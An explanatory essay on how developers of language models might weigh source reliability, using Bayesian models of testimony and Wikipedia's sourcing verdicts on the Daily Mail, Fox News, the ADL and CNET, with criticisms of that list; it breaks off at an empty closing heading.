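# Teaching language models which sources to trust: what encyclopedia sourcing rules, outlet ratings and data filters can contribute

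## What it means for a source to be reliable, and where a model could learn it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text written by millions of people. Many models also search the web before answering a question. Only some of the people who write this text check their facts, so developers have reason to make a model give those writers more weight. They can remove unreliable text before training, label text with its origin, or rank more reliable search results higher. It is difficult to judge sources by accuracy alone, so that a model does not favour one political side's newspapers merely because its developers do.

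In November 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) ran an Associated Press story reporting that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had changed its website to contradict the longtime scientific conclusion that vaccines do not cause autism. On the current version of the page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency calls its own earlier denial of a link "not an evidence-based claim", on the ground that research has not yet ruled one out. A third document, invented for this example, is an anonymous post claiming that scientists have proven that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* that 63% of US adults had heard this claim by April 2025, though fewer than 5% called it definitely true.

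The newspaper says no, the agency says nobody knows, and the post says yes. A model that gave the three equal weight would give a muddled answer to a question where the science is clear. A rule of following official sources would have worked for years and then failed on 19 November 2025, when the agency changed its page. Preferring the newest document fails in the same way. The model needs some estimate of how often each source is right about this sort of question.

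### Reliability and lean

Reliability here means how often a source's factual claims on a given subject and in a given period are true. The CDC's page *Autism and Vaccines* shows why the period matters. An older version stated flatly that vaccines do not cause autism, and it pointed to nine studies since 2003, funded or conducted by the CDC, that found no link between autism and the preservative thimerosal. The agency later changed the wording under the same title, and different people apparently decided on the text. CDC sources told CBS News that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, the agency's parent department, devised the new wording, whereas earlier changes had always gone through the agency's own subject experts. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported in July that the agency had revised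 the page again but kept the disputed sentence. A single score for the whole website, averaged over all years, would be too low for the old page and too high for the new one.

A source's reliability also depends on the subject, though the evidence for this is harder to interpret. Sean O'Leary, who chairs the infectious disease committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that it was no longer clear whether anyone could trust information from the CDC. That worry is reasonable if the same appointees can rewrite any page. But a false page about autism is only indirect evidence about the agency's measles counts, and a rater who wants to mark those down should check some of them. The claims within the autism page also vary in quality. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" remains, with an asterisk, above text that disputes it. Further down, the agency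 concedes that the major reviews found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, with a high strength of evidence, before criticising the underlying studies.

A source's partisan lean is the political side that its choice of stories, wording and opinions favours, and it is separate from reliability. Imagine a magazine that investigates only one party's officials, but always obtains the documents and corrects its errors. It has a strong lean and is highly reliable. A website that rewrites press releases from both parties without calling anyone to check them has almost no lean, but its figures are often wrong. A model that learned to distrust slant would trust the website over the magazine.

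A reliable source can still be politically slanted. Every sentence in the magazine may be true, yet a reader who sees nothing else may come away believing that only one party has crooks. That reader would also need accurate sources from the other side, which a reliability score alone cannot identify.

A rating has a partisan bias if it holds one side's sources to a stricter standard of accuracy than the other's, so a fair rating can still give the two sides unequal scores. KFF found Republican parents more likely than others to express doubt or lean towards believing the vaccine claim. Raters who apply the same standard to every outlet may well mark down more outlets with Republican audiences on this subject, and more outlets with Democratic audiences on some other.

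### How much a report should move a reader

Philosophers use the word testimony for what other people tell us, and the usual formal treatment handles it as evidence, much like a reading from an instrument. The weight of a report depends on two rates: how often the source asserts a claim of this kind when it is true, and how often it does so when the claim is false. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, set the problem out with Bayes' rule:

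P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) / [P(h) × P(e|h) + P(not h) × P(e|not h)]

Here h is the claim and e is the report. P(h), the prior, is the probability the reader gave the claim before seeing the report, and P(h|e) is the probability the reader should give it afterwards.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2 and appears in a source that asserts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The bottom adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, the probability that the claim is false and the source asserts it anyway. The result is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69, so a single report makes an unlikely claim probable. A source with rates of 60% and 40% would raise the probability only to 0.12 / 0.44, or 0.27.

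The ratio of the two rates is 9 for the 90/10 source and 1.5 for the 60/40 source. Each independent report multiplies the odds by its source's ratio. A prior of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, so two independent 60/40 reports give odds of 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.5625, which is a probability of 0.36. If the second source copied the first, its report would have appeared whether the claim was true or false. Its ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 0.27, its value after the first report.

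A reader who takes six copies of one 60/40 report for six independent reports ends up at 0.74, more confident than the 90/10 source would justify. Copies are common on the web, even in respectable outlets. Any other paper that printed the same Associated Press story about the CDC added no evidence. Some sources are neither copies nor fully independent, such as two witnesses with the same background. Genuine agreement does count as evidence. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, treat coherence as the property of a set of reports that, other things equal, raises our confidence in them when they come from independent and partially reliable sources.

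Reliability, the share of a source's published claims that are true, depends on both the two rates in Bayes' rule and the share of candidate claims that are true. Suppose a source asserts 90% of the true claims it considers and 10% of the false ones. If half of the candidate claims are true, 90% of what it asserts will be true. On a subject where only a fifth are true, the same rates give 69%. An outlet can therefore have a high average from football scores and weather and still be a poor guide to a disputed medical claim, which is another reason to judge reliability by subject.

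Real readers seldom know the rates, and this is the situation that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled. In their model, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe it, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which asserts the claim with some fixed probability a whatever the truth. The reader doesn't know which, and gives the source a probability r of being reliable. Writing h now for the prior of the claim, a report in its favour changes both estimates:

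- probability of the claim: h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]
- probability that the source is reliable: hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

A reader can treat a partly reliable source as a mixture of the two types, reliable and unreliable. Partisan lean legitimately enters the calculation through a, the probability that an unreliable source would print the claim whether or not it is true. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2 and its source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If the claim suits the source's side and a is 0.8, the report raises the claim's probability only to 0.36. If the claim embarrasses that side and a is 0.2, the report raises it to 0.60. This discount is fair as long as it applies to left and right alike. It depends on whether the particular claim helps or hurts the source's side, so it can't serve as a general penalty on an outlet for having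 a lean.

Perfect reliability is a harsh standard, though. Merdes and colleagues point out that in the original model, a source that contradicts itself even once cannot be reliable, and the reader goes back to the prior. A newspaper that corrected an error would no longer have any effect on what the reader believes. The next example therefore uses a good source that is right 90% of the time.

### Judging a source by what one already believes

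Two readers encounter an unfamiliar source. The believer gives a certain claim a probability of 0.9, and the doubter gives it 0.1. Both think the source is equally likely to be good or random. A good source asserts a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, while a random source asserts it half the time either way. The source then asserts the claim.

The believer expects a good source to make that assertion with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a random one with probability 0.5, so the believer's trust in the source rises from 0.5 to 0.82 / 1.32 = 0.62. The doubter expects a good source to make it with probability only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the doubter's trust falls to 0.18 / 0.68 = 0.26.

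Neither reader has made an arithmetic mistake or wishes the source harm, and both move towards the claim, the believer to 0.95 and the doubter to 0.21. But they now trust the source to different degrees. If it reports on an unrelated matter where both start at 0.5, the believer goes to 0.75 and the doubter to 0.61. If it instead makes two more separate claims that divide the readers as the first did, the believer's trust reaches 0.82 and the doubter's falls to 0.04, though nobody has checked whether the source was right. If the claims are political and the doubter's job is to rate outlets, the doubter will give the source a partisan rating while sincerely believing that it reflects accuracy.

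Merdes and colleagues introduce the problem with a case much like the one above, in which a reader sees an acquaintance on social media endorse the idea that vaccination causes autism. They call this way of judging sources expectation-based, and contrast it with outcome-based judgement, which compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. People seem to judge by expectation. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how participants revise their view of a source after it reports something unlikely, and the results supported Bovens and Hartmann's account.

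It is less clear whether they should. Merdes and colleagues gave simulated readers ten reports from one source, whose true accuracy they varied from 0 to 1, and measured how far the readers' final belief lay from the truth. Some readers revised their trust after every report, using either Bovens and Hartmann's model or a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which also allows for a source that is consistently wrong. Others assumed an accuracy of 0.66 throughout. When the readers began with no view on the claim, those who revised their trust ended up barely closer to the truth than those who didn't. None of the readers did well with a source that was wrong most of the time, because a reader who begins with mild trust mistakes consistent falsehoods for confirmation.

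Judging sources by whether their claims match what we expect can still be reasonable, as when someone distrusts a stranger who asserts that the Earth is flat. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) summarises the earlier simulations as showing that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when the reader's background knowledge is accurate enough. In the 2020 simulations, readers who knew how often claims of the relevant kind are true estimated their sources better, but their beliefs about the claim itself improved only a little. When such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, these readers gave the reports almost no weight. The method therefore works best on settled questions, and less well on politically contested ones, where the background knowledge is itself in dispute.

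The effect grows among many readers. Hahn and colleagues simulated populations of 30, 60 and 90 people who cared only about accuracy and received evidence that was right between 55% and 75% of the time. They counted a population as polarised if at least one member's belief in the claim ended up above 0.999 and at least one member's ended up below 0.001. Isolated people with fixed trust in their sources never polarised. Isolated people who judged sources by how well the evidence matched their expectations sometimes did. Polarisation was higher when such people could also talk to one another, and it increased with the size of the network. The simulated people are very simple, so the numbers should not be applied to a real electorate, but the results do show that people can polarise without ill will. Henderson and Gebharter reach a related result in *The role of source reliability in belief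 polarisation*. In their model, people's opinions about the claim do not affect how they process the evidence, yet people can still polarise if they merely start with different views of which sources are reliable.

The obvious remedy is to judge sources by outcomes wherever possible. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a new pregnancy test, which its makers try on many women, pregnant and not, to record how often it is right. For a news outlet, the equivalent would be to have people who cannot see the outlet's name check a sample of its factual claims against records. This takes a lot of work, and it isn't always possible. As Hahn and colleagues also note, many claims concern single events, such as whether Oswald murdered Kennedy, for which no run of outcomes exists. Raters then rely on indirect signs, such as whether an outlet prints corrections, and somebody has to show that those signs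 correlate with accuracy.

### Where a model meets its sources

A language model meets sources at three stages, and the errors described above have a counterpart at each.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to give the token that came next a higher probability. This process doesn't directly reward truth. If 70% of the documents that raise a question answer no, 30% answer yes, and nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups, the best prediction is 70% no and 30% yes. Each copy of a document counts separately unless developers remove the duplicates. True claims may have some advantage because careful writers who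 work separately tend to agree, while errors tend to vary, but this doesn't help against a popular error that many documents repeat. Where the text contains a clue to its origin, such as a web address or a manner of writing, the model predicts better if it learns what each kind of source tends to assert. It can learn this way that official pages and anonymous posts differ on vaccines without learning to favor the accurate sources in its own answers.

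That tendency depends heavily on later training. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, people or other models grade them, and developers adjust its parameters to make highly graded answers more likely. This training turns a model that could continue any document into one that answers questions, and it determines which of the conflicting answers in its corpus the model gives by default. Developers can reward answers that rest on accurate sources, or that mention that an agency has reversed its position. But the graders are readers like the believer and the doubter. If they mark an answer down because they distrust a source that contradicts what they think, the model learns their expectations.

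In retrieval, a search system finds documents that match a user's question and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model uses these passages to write its answer, but its parameters don't change. Retrieval lets a model use pages that did not exist when its training ended, and newer text is usually better. The CDC's vaccine page is an exception. A model whose corpus ends in early 2025 learned the page's older, accurate wording, while a search today returns the newer wording under the same title.

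There are, then, three points at which a developer can bring reliability in:

- Which text to keep. Developers can leave out documents from unreliable sources before pretraining, or documents that get a low score from a quality classifier, a small model that grades text. The model then learns less from the anonymous post, but it may also be worse at recognising the claim when a user repeats it.
- How to label the text. They can keep the post and put a source tag, such as the web domain, in front of every document. The model can then link claims to their origin, and later training can build on those links.
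- How to weigh retrieved text. They can attach a number to each source before anyone reads the document, a reliability prior, and let it affect which passages reach the model or how much each one counts in the answer.

Each of these requires someone to judge which sources are reliable on which subjects. English Wikipedia's volunteer editors have publicly debated several hundred sources and published their conclusions.

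## Using an encyclopedia's decisions about sources

Wikipedia's rules forbid original research, so the accuracy of an article depends on the sources its volunteer editors choose to cite. Editors often disagree about sources, and they settle these disagreements in public and keep a record. A developer can therefore read both the verdicts and the arguments behind them. Many verdicts apply only to certain subjects or years.

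### How editors reach a verdict

The basic rule in Wikipedia's reliable sources guideline is to use published, third-party sources "with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy". Editors can judge a piece of writing, its author and its publisher separately, and they count printed corrections in a publisher's favour. On paper, Wikipedia already separates reliability from lean, so sources don't have to be neutral, as one editor reminded the others during an argument about Al Jazeera on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, *Archive 421* (2023).

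The noticeboard is a public page where anyone can ask whether a source is good enough. It is mainly for questions about using a source for a particular statement on a particular page, as an editor explained in the noticeboard's *Archive 426* (2024). When the same source keeps coming up, someone can open a request for comment, a formal discussion that any editor may join. Participants state which verdict they prefer and why. An editor who took no part then reads the discussion and writes a closing summary, which becomes the verdict until a newer discussion overturns it. This editor is supposed to weigh the arguments, not just count votes. Panels of administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, close some of the most contentious cases.

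Since 2018 editors have collected the results in a table, the perennial sources list. In a 2022 version of Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, they define five categories:

- Generally reliable: editors agree that the source is reliable in most cases within its areas of expertise. A good newspaper may qualify on politics and not on philosophy.
- No consensus, or marginally reliable: editors could not agree, or they agreed that the source is usable only in some circumstances.
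- Generally unreliable: editors should normally avoid the source, and should never use it for claims about a living person.
- Deprecated: after a request for comment, editors generally prohibit the source as a reference for facts. Software may warn anyone who tries to cite it, but the editor can dismiss the warning.
- Blacklisted: software blocks links to the site, usually because people have spammed them.

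Wikipedia editors blacklist sites in response to abuse, so blacklisting shouldn't be treated as the lowest rating on a scale of accuracy. The petition site Change.org is on the blacklist because people used links to it to canvass for signatures. Editors blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, in 2025 on evidence that it planned to expose the identities of Wikipedia editors. They also deprecated it for promoting disinformation, and only that decision concerns its reliability.

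The list covers only sources that editors have disputed. To enter it, a source generally needs two significant discussions or one request for comment, and a discussion can count as significant with as few as two participants. A source's absence from the list doesn't indicate whether it is reliable. Editors may never have discussed it because it is excellent, obscure or obviously rubbish. For example, they rarely deprecate satire sites. The rule is loose in practice, and one editor complained in Wikipedia's *Archive 11* that people start formal discussions just to add entries, even for sources as obvious as the BBC.

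D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, counted 184 generally reliable web domains on the list in March 2023, along with 137 without consensus, 178 generally unreliable, 125 deprecated and 569 blacklisted. Domains get onto the list through disputes and spam, so the 15% rated generally reliable is not an estimate for the whole web. They also found 376,566 different domains in the Wikipedia articles they collected on five topics, over 300 times as many as the list contains. A developer who dropped every unlisted domain would lose nearly all the text, while trusting them all would let in unreliable sources that nobody had discussed. Unlisted sources need their own rating, or a default value that marks their reliability as unknown.

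Editors also do not intend the list as a whitelist or a ban list. A generally reliable newspaper still makes mistakes and prints opinion columns, and a deprecated website is still a good source for what its owners believe.

### The Daily Mail

Wikipedia's first deprecation of a source began in January 2017, when an editor named Hillbillyholiday proposed prohibiting the Daily Mail, a British tabloid. Of 84 editors, 58 supported the motion (Mayhew, 2017, *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail as ‘cynical politically motivated attempt’*). Five administrators endorsed the result about a month after the debate started, citing the paper's "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". They noted that supporters had given examples, in a passage that Nieman Lab reprinted.

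Opponents argued that the Mail was reliable on some subjects and may have been more reliable in the past. One said the real problem was editors who didn't know when a tabloid was a suitable source. A spokesperson for the newspaper defended it by saying that the paper and its website had published more than half a million stories in the previous year, and that the press regulator IPSO had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. That is fewer than one upheld complaint per 125,000 stories. No newspaper is that accurate, and most errors never lead to a formal complaint, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the Mail is wrong.

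The supporters' evidence has the opposite weakness. If a paper published half a million stories a year and 1% were false, a critic could choose from 5,000 bad examples while the other 99% were fine. Examples can show that a paper prints falsehoods, and some may reveal carelessness or invention that no decent editor would tolerate, but they can't show how often it does so. Nobody in the dispute seems to have checked a random sample of the Mail's claims and done the same for a rival.

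The Times objected that the editors seemed to care less about accuracy than about their "dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions". The Mail also called the decision politically motivated. It's hard to rule this out for every voter, and Hillbillyholiday added to the suspicion by remarking afterwards, apparently as a joke, that the proposal had used "Mail-style tactics" such as misrepresenting sources. But dislike of conservative opinions can't be the whole explanation, because editors rate The Daily Telegraph, a conservative paper, as generally reliable. A better test of political bias would compare how editors treat the Mail and a left-wing tabloid with a similar record of errors.

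Many journalists wrongly called the ruling a ban. *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia* (TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth, 2017) reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, described it as a general recommendation by volunteers. Will Oremus of Slate praised the decision but worried about the precedent, since "bans are binary, whereas journalistic credibility lies on a spectrum". Editors were confused too, and two years later one complained in the noticeboard's *Archive 280* (2019) that people kept using the word "deprecate" without agreeing on what it meant.

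On Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, editors have since defined deprecation as a record of a source's existing poor standing, meant mainly to avoid repeating the argument. They add that each old citation still deserves its own review. Editors upheld the ruling on the Mail in 2019, but they still allow the paper as a source about itself, and some allow its older articles for historical matters. They advise against using the paper's website for those articles because they don't trust it to reproduce what the paper originally printed.

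### Fox News

In their first major discussion of Fox News, in 2010, editors concluded that the network was politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 a panel of three administrators found "no consensus regarding the reliability" of Fox, as its competitor CNN (2020) reported, and advised editors to use it with caution for contentious claims about politics and science. Critics had pointed to coverage that played down COVID-19, to misinformation about climate change and to stories about nonexistent "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. Fox was still considered generally reliable on other subjects.

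Another request for comment opened on 30 July 2022 and ran for nearly eight weeks. *Discussion report* (2022), in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost, gives its length as 637,011 bytes, roughly as much text as a novel. The arguments are in the noticeboard's *Archive 385*. Critics listed failed fact checks, manipulated images and news articles that mixed in opinion. The proposer also quoted press reports that Fox had laid off staff in its research and fact-checking division before the 2020 election and more than a dozen digital reporters after the Capitol riot. Defenders answered that many of the errors were in headlines, which Wikipedia already treats as unreliable, or on talk shows, which the discussion didn't cover. They also said that every large outlet makes mistakes and that Fox publishes corrections.

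The closer, an administrator called KevinL, found a consensus for the middle category. Fox was not good enough for exceptional claims, but there was too little support for discouraging the use of its routine coverage. The category stayed the same, but in 2020 it meant that editors had failed to agree, and in 2022 it meant that they agreed the source was marginal. A program that read only the category would not detect this change.

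KevinL also remarked that the guideline gives very little guidance on how reliable a source has to be. I suspect this is why many participants were arguing past each other. Both sides accepted that Fox and other outlets made errors, but they disagreed over how many errors are too many. Without a threshold or a measured error rate, editors have to rely on their general impressions of Fox, and in that situation the views of the believer and the doubter grow further apart.

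Some of the arguments had little to do with accuracy. Several editors said volunteers shouldn't have to separate "good Fox from bad Fox", because checking an article means finding a better source, which they might as well cite instead. This is sensible for an encyclopedia, which needs only one good reference per claim. But a language model's developers can check every article automatically, and they may want the accurate part of Fox's output even if extracting it by hand wouldn't be worth a volunteer's time.

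Another editor partly relied on a new rating by NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites. If NewsGuard's rating influenced Wikipedia's, anyone who combines the two is not combining independent evidence.

Editors discussed Fox News again in 2023, and by June 2024 they had rated its coverage of politics and science generally unreliable. What the rating covers is still not entirely clear. When someone asked in March 2025 whether it applied to local stations that Fox owns, an editor replied in the noticeboard's *Archive 472* (2025) that it probably depends on the article, since the rating would cover reposted Fox News stories but not independent local reporting.

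### The Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes data on hate groups. In 2022 it had one entry on the list, as a generally reliable source, with a note that some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. In April 2024 editors opened a discussion that drew 120 participants over two months. They separately considered the ADL's reliability on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, on antisemitism, and in its database of hate symbols.

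Opinions ranged from enthusiastic defence of the ADL in every context to the view that it was "categorically unreliable". Critics pointed out that the ADL had changed its method to count pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They also cited its use of a definition of antisemitism that some consider too broad, and statements by its chief executive that its own staff had criticised. The closers found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published false statements about the conflict without retracting them.

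As a result, the first part of the current list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/1*, has three entries for the ADL. One rates it generally unreliable on the conflict, including antisemitism connected with it. Another covers antisemitism that doesn't involve Israel or Zionism. Its category is "no consensus", though the accompanying text is more favorable and describes the ADL as roughly reliable, case by case. The third rates the ADL generally reliable on everything else, including American extremism. Editors accept the hate symbol database for the existence of a symbol and simple facts about it, but not for details such as the symbol's history.

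The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that it would be a real problem for American Jews if journalists and others began to ignore the ADL's data while antisemitism was rising. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it doesn't intervene in such decisions. Stephen Harrison argued in Slate in 2025 that headlines had exaggerated the decision, since editors can still cite the ADL on other subjects. He conceded that Wikipedians could explain better why they treat advocacy groups differently.

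A developer should separate two kinds of evidence in this case. The first is false statements that an organisation refuses to correct, which bear directly on its reliability. The second is disputed classifications, such as whether a given protest counts as antisemitic, which depend on the definition used. Someone who rejects the ADL's definition will find its count inflated, even if the count is accurate under that definition. Rating the ADL as less reliable because of its choice of definition would amount to taking a side. It is better to attribute the definition to the ADL, as editors agreed to do when they cite its description of a person or group as antisemitic.

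### CNET

The technology website CNET has three entries in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/2*, one for each period of its recent history. Editors rate its technology articles from before October 2020 as generally reliable. Red Ventures, a digital marketing company, bought the site that month, and executives later pressed staff to write more favourably about advertisers. Editors have no consensus on articles from the two years after the sale.

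In November 2022 CNET began using an AI tool to produce articles quickly so it could rank higher in search results. The tool wrote more than 70 finance articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and CNET corrected over half of them. It disclosed the practice only after Futurism and The Verge reported it. Editors rate everything CNET has published since that November as generally unreliable.

This is the easiest of the four disputes because editors have something close to an error rate. If over half of a batch needed corrections, they don't have to argue about reputation. Even so, 70 finance articles are a small and unusual part of CNET's output, and a phone review that an experienced journalist wrote in 2023 may be good. Editors extended their distrust to such reviews because management had hidden the AI tool and the worries about advertisers remained. They also note that the reasons for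 distrust may no longer apply, because another publisher, Ziff Davis, bought CNET in August 2024.

### What a single score per domain would lose

A developer who wanted to keep the detail of these four verdicts would need something like the following table.

| Source | Subject | Publication date | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | All | Some leeway for old articles | Deprecated | Usable for statements about itself |
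| Fox News | Politics and science | Not split here | Generally unreliable | Independent local reporting probably exempt |
| ADL | Israeli–Palestinian conflict | Not split | Generally unreliable | Uncorrected false statements |
| ADL | Antisemitism, excluding Israel and Zionism | Not split | No consensus | Judge case by case |
| ADL | Other subjects | Not split | Generally reliable | Attribute its labelling of people and groups |
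| CNET | Technology | Before October 2020 | Generally reliable | Predates the sale to Red Ventures |
| CNET | All | October 2020 to October 2022 | No consensus | Pressure to please advertisers |
| CNET | All | Since November 2022 | Generally unreliable | AI-written errors; new owner in 2024 |

If the developer instead gave each domain one number, with 1 for generally reliable, 0.5 for no consensus and 0 for generally unreliable, CNET and the ADL would both average 0.5. A careful laptop review from 2015 would get the same weight as an AI-written article on compound interest, and the ADL's description of a neo-Nazi symbol the same weight as its claims about Gaza. In nearly every case, that weight would be too high or too low.

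A domain name is a poor guide to who wrote something. Dailymail.com once belonged to the Charleston Daily Mail, an American newspaper unrelated to the British Daily Mail, and Wikipedia still contains links from that time. Before 2011, aljazeera.com belonged to a magazine with no connection to the broadcaster. Wikipedia's editors trust the professionally edited articles on Atlas Obscura, a travel website, but not its user-written descriptions of places. They consider Associated Press stories generally reliable wherever they appear, so a filter that removed a weak local paper would also remove the reliable Associated Press stories it carried.

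Developers can use the editors' recorded reasons to decide how to treat a source. If editors distrust a site because anyone can write on it, an article there by a known expert may be an exception. If they distrust it because it copies Wikipedia, as AllMovie has since a change of ownership, its text may be accurate but adds no independent evidence. Developers can also use the reasons to see where editors considered more than accuracy. The entry on The Canary, a British site, lists left-wing bias among its faults, along with sensationalism and selective reporting. A developer who wants to rate only reliability would have to check whether the other faults are enough to justify the verdict.

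The list doesn't give probabilities. "Generally reliable" might mean that 99% of an outlet's claims are true, or 90%, and editors have never set a figure. To use the categories in Bayes' rule, a developer would have to check a sample of claims from each category and estimate how often its sources assert true claims and how often they assert false ones. That would take much less work than rating every outlet from scratch.

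### What the rulings changed

Editors do act on the verdicts. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023), found that the median life of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after editors had deprecated or blacklisted its source. Software contributes to this by automatically removing links to many deprecated sources when new or unregistered users add them. The finding is good evidence that the list changes what Wikipedia cites, but it does not show whether the articles became more accurate, since an editor can delete a weak citation and leave the false sentence in place.

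The effect reaches beyond the list because some AI developers train quality classifiers to favour the kind of page that Wikipedia cites. It also complicates attempts to extend the list. D'Ignazi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a domain is reliable from the way editors treat it. Useful clues included how long citations to the domain survive and whether registered editors are the ones who remove them. Judged by the list's ratings on English articles about climate change, the model identified 83% of the unreliable domains, and 83% of the domains it flagged were unreliable.

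This method would rate thousands of unlisted domains with little effort. But the researchers collected their data in late 2023 and early 2024, when the list had existed for years. Editors remove citations to deprecated sources quickly partly because those sources are deprecated, so some of the model's success comes from detecting the list's own effects. The model may do worse on unlisted domains, where the list has had no such effect.

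The rulings also changed who edits Wikipedia. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Sverrir Steinsson, 2023) traces how the site came to take sides on contested subjects, openly oppose pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and be seen as leaning liberal in American politics. Classifying news sources was part of that process. Editors in what Steinsson calls the pro-fringe camp lost arguments, grew discontented and left, so the remaining editors had fewer opponents in the next dispute.

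If the editors who left were mostly promoting conspiracy theories, accuracy probably improved. But the camp Steinsson describes includes editors more supportive of conservatism as well as those more supportive of pseudoscience, and losing the first group is very different from losing the second. A fair discussion needs conservative editors who can prove that a Fox story was correct. Developers should therefore ask who was still there to contest a verdict, especially a later one.

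### The case against the list

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now a fierce critic of it, calls for getting rid of the list in *Abolish source blacklists*. He notes that the list rates The New York Times, CNN, MSNBC and Mother Jones as generally reliable, while editors have deprecated Breitbart, the Daily Caller and The Epoch Times. He argues that editors treat the list as binding even though it isn't official policy. He says that it keeps out conservative and religious viewpoints and facts that only disfavoured outlets report, and that it drives conservative editors away. His examples of stories that mainstream outlets were slow to accept include Hunter Biden's laptop and the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

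A column in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that the Heritage Foundation used to publish, similarly objected that editors recommend CNN, which has settled a defamation suit, but reject Fox and Newsmax. In 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, called the list a blacklist of conservative media. The New York Post, which editors rate as generally unreliable outside entertainment, cited the group in an editorial urging technology companies to block Wikipedia.

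Left-wing sites are on the list too. Editors deprecated Occupy Democrats in 2018, following the precedent of the Daily Mail, as they record in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/6*, and they deprecated The Grayzone in 2020. They rate The Canary, AlterNet, CounterPunch and Daily Kos as generally unreliable. These cases refute the claim that editors punish only the right, but they don't show that both sides face the same standard. Editors could be strict with only the worst sites on the left while also being strict with middling ones on the right.

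Sanger's lists have the same limitation. Biased editors would reject more right-wing outlets, but so would fair editors if those outlets published more falsehoods. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found a moderate liberal lean in the news outlets Wikipedia cites, but citation counts alone can't separate the two explanations either. Comparing similar outlets near the boundary would reveal more. Wikipedia's editors rate The Nation, a left-wing opinion magazine, as generally reliable, and National Review, a conservative one, as only marginal. That difference would be hard to defend if equal samples of the magazines' factual claims were equally accurate.

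Sanger's point about missing stories is the most serious one for a language model. In the Fox discussion, an editor argued that it doesn't matter if Fox ignores a story that embarrasses its side, because other outlets will report it. This is true only if the approved outlets, taken together, have reason to investigate everyone. If nearly all of them lean one way, some true stories that embarrass that side will appear first, or only, in low-rated outlets. A model should still discount a single report from an unreliable outlet, but it shouldn't treat other outlets' silence as strong evidence that the report is false.

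He proposes letting editors cite almost anything, provided they say who made each controversial claim. That would preserve more information than a ban, and developers do something similar when they label their training text instead of deleting it. But a source's name means little to a reader who doesn't know its record. With attribution alone, a reader of the vaccine documents would know that they came from a newspaper, an agency and an anonymous poster, but not which to believe.

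Britta Gustafson, a longtime editor, replied to Sanger in Techdirt's *Wikipedia stories* in July 2026. She argued that the rules already support balanced articles, because a disputed claim pushes editors to find more and better sources, but that this takes patience and skill. By then Wikipedia had banned Sanger for canvassing, which means recruiting like-minded people from outside to influence discussions. The ban has no bearing on whether his criticism of the list is right. Gustafson also said that his proposed project on intellectual diversity was not itself an offence.

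Other critics object that the editors are anonymous. According to Techdirt, House Republicans demanded information in 2025 that would identify editors, in a dispute over coverage of Israel and Palestine. Sanger wants to end anonymity for the most powerful administrators. Editors have reason to resist being identified. TeeVeeed and colleagues reported that one editor, Hillbillyholiday, said Daily Mail staff had twice turned up unannounced at a relative's home. The Heritage Foundation had also planned to expose editors' identities.

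Still, anonymity is a problem for anyone who reuses the verdicts, because nobody can check whether the people behind 120 pseudonyms started from different beliefs. A developer who wanted a balanced panel could show the evidence from a Wikipedia discussion to new raters, give each political side equal weight, and see whether the panel reaches the same verdict.

### An encyclopedia without the list

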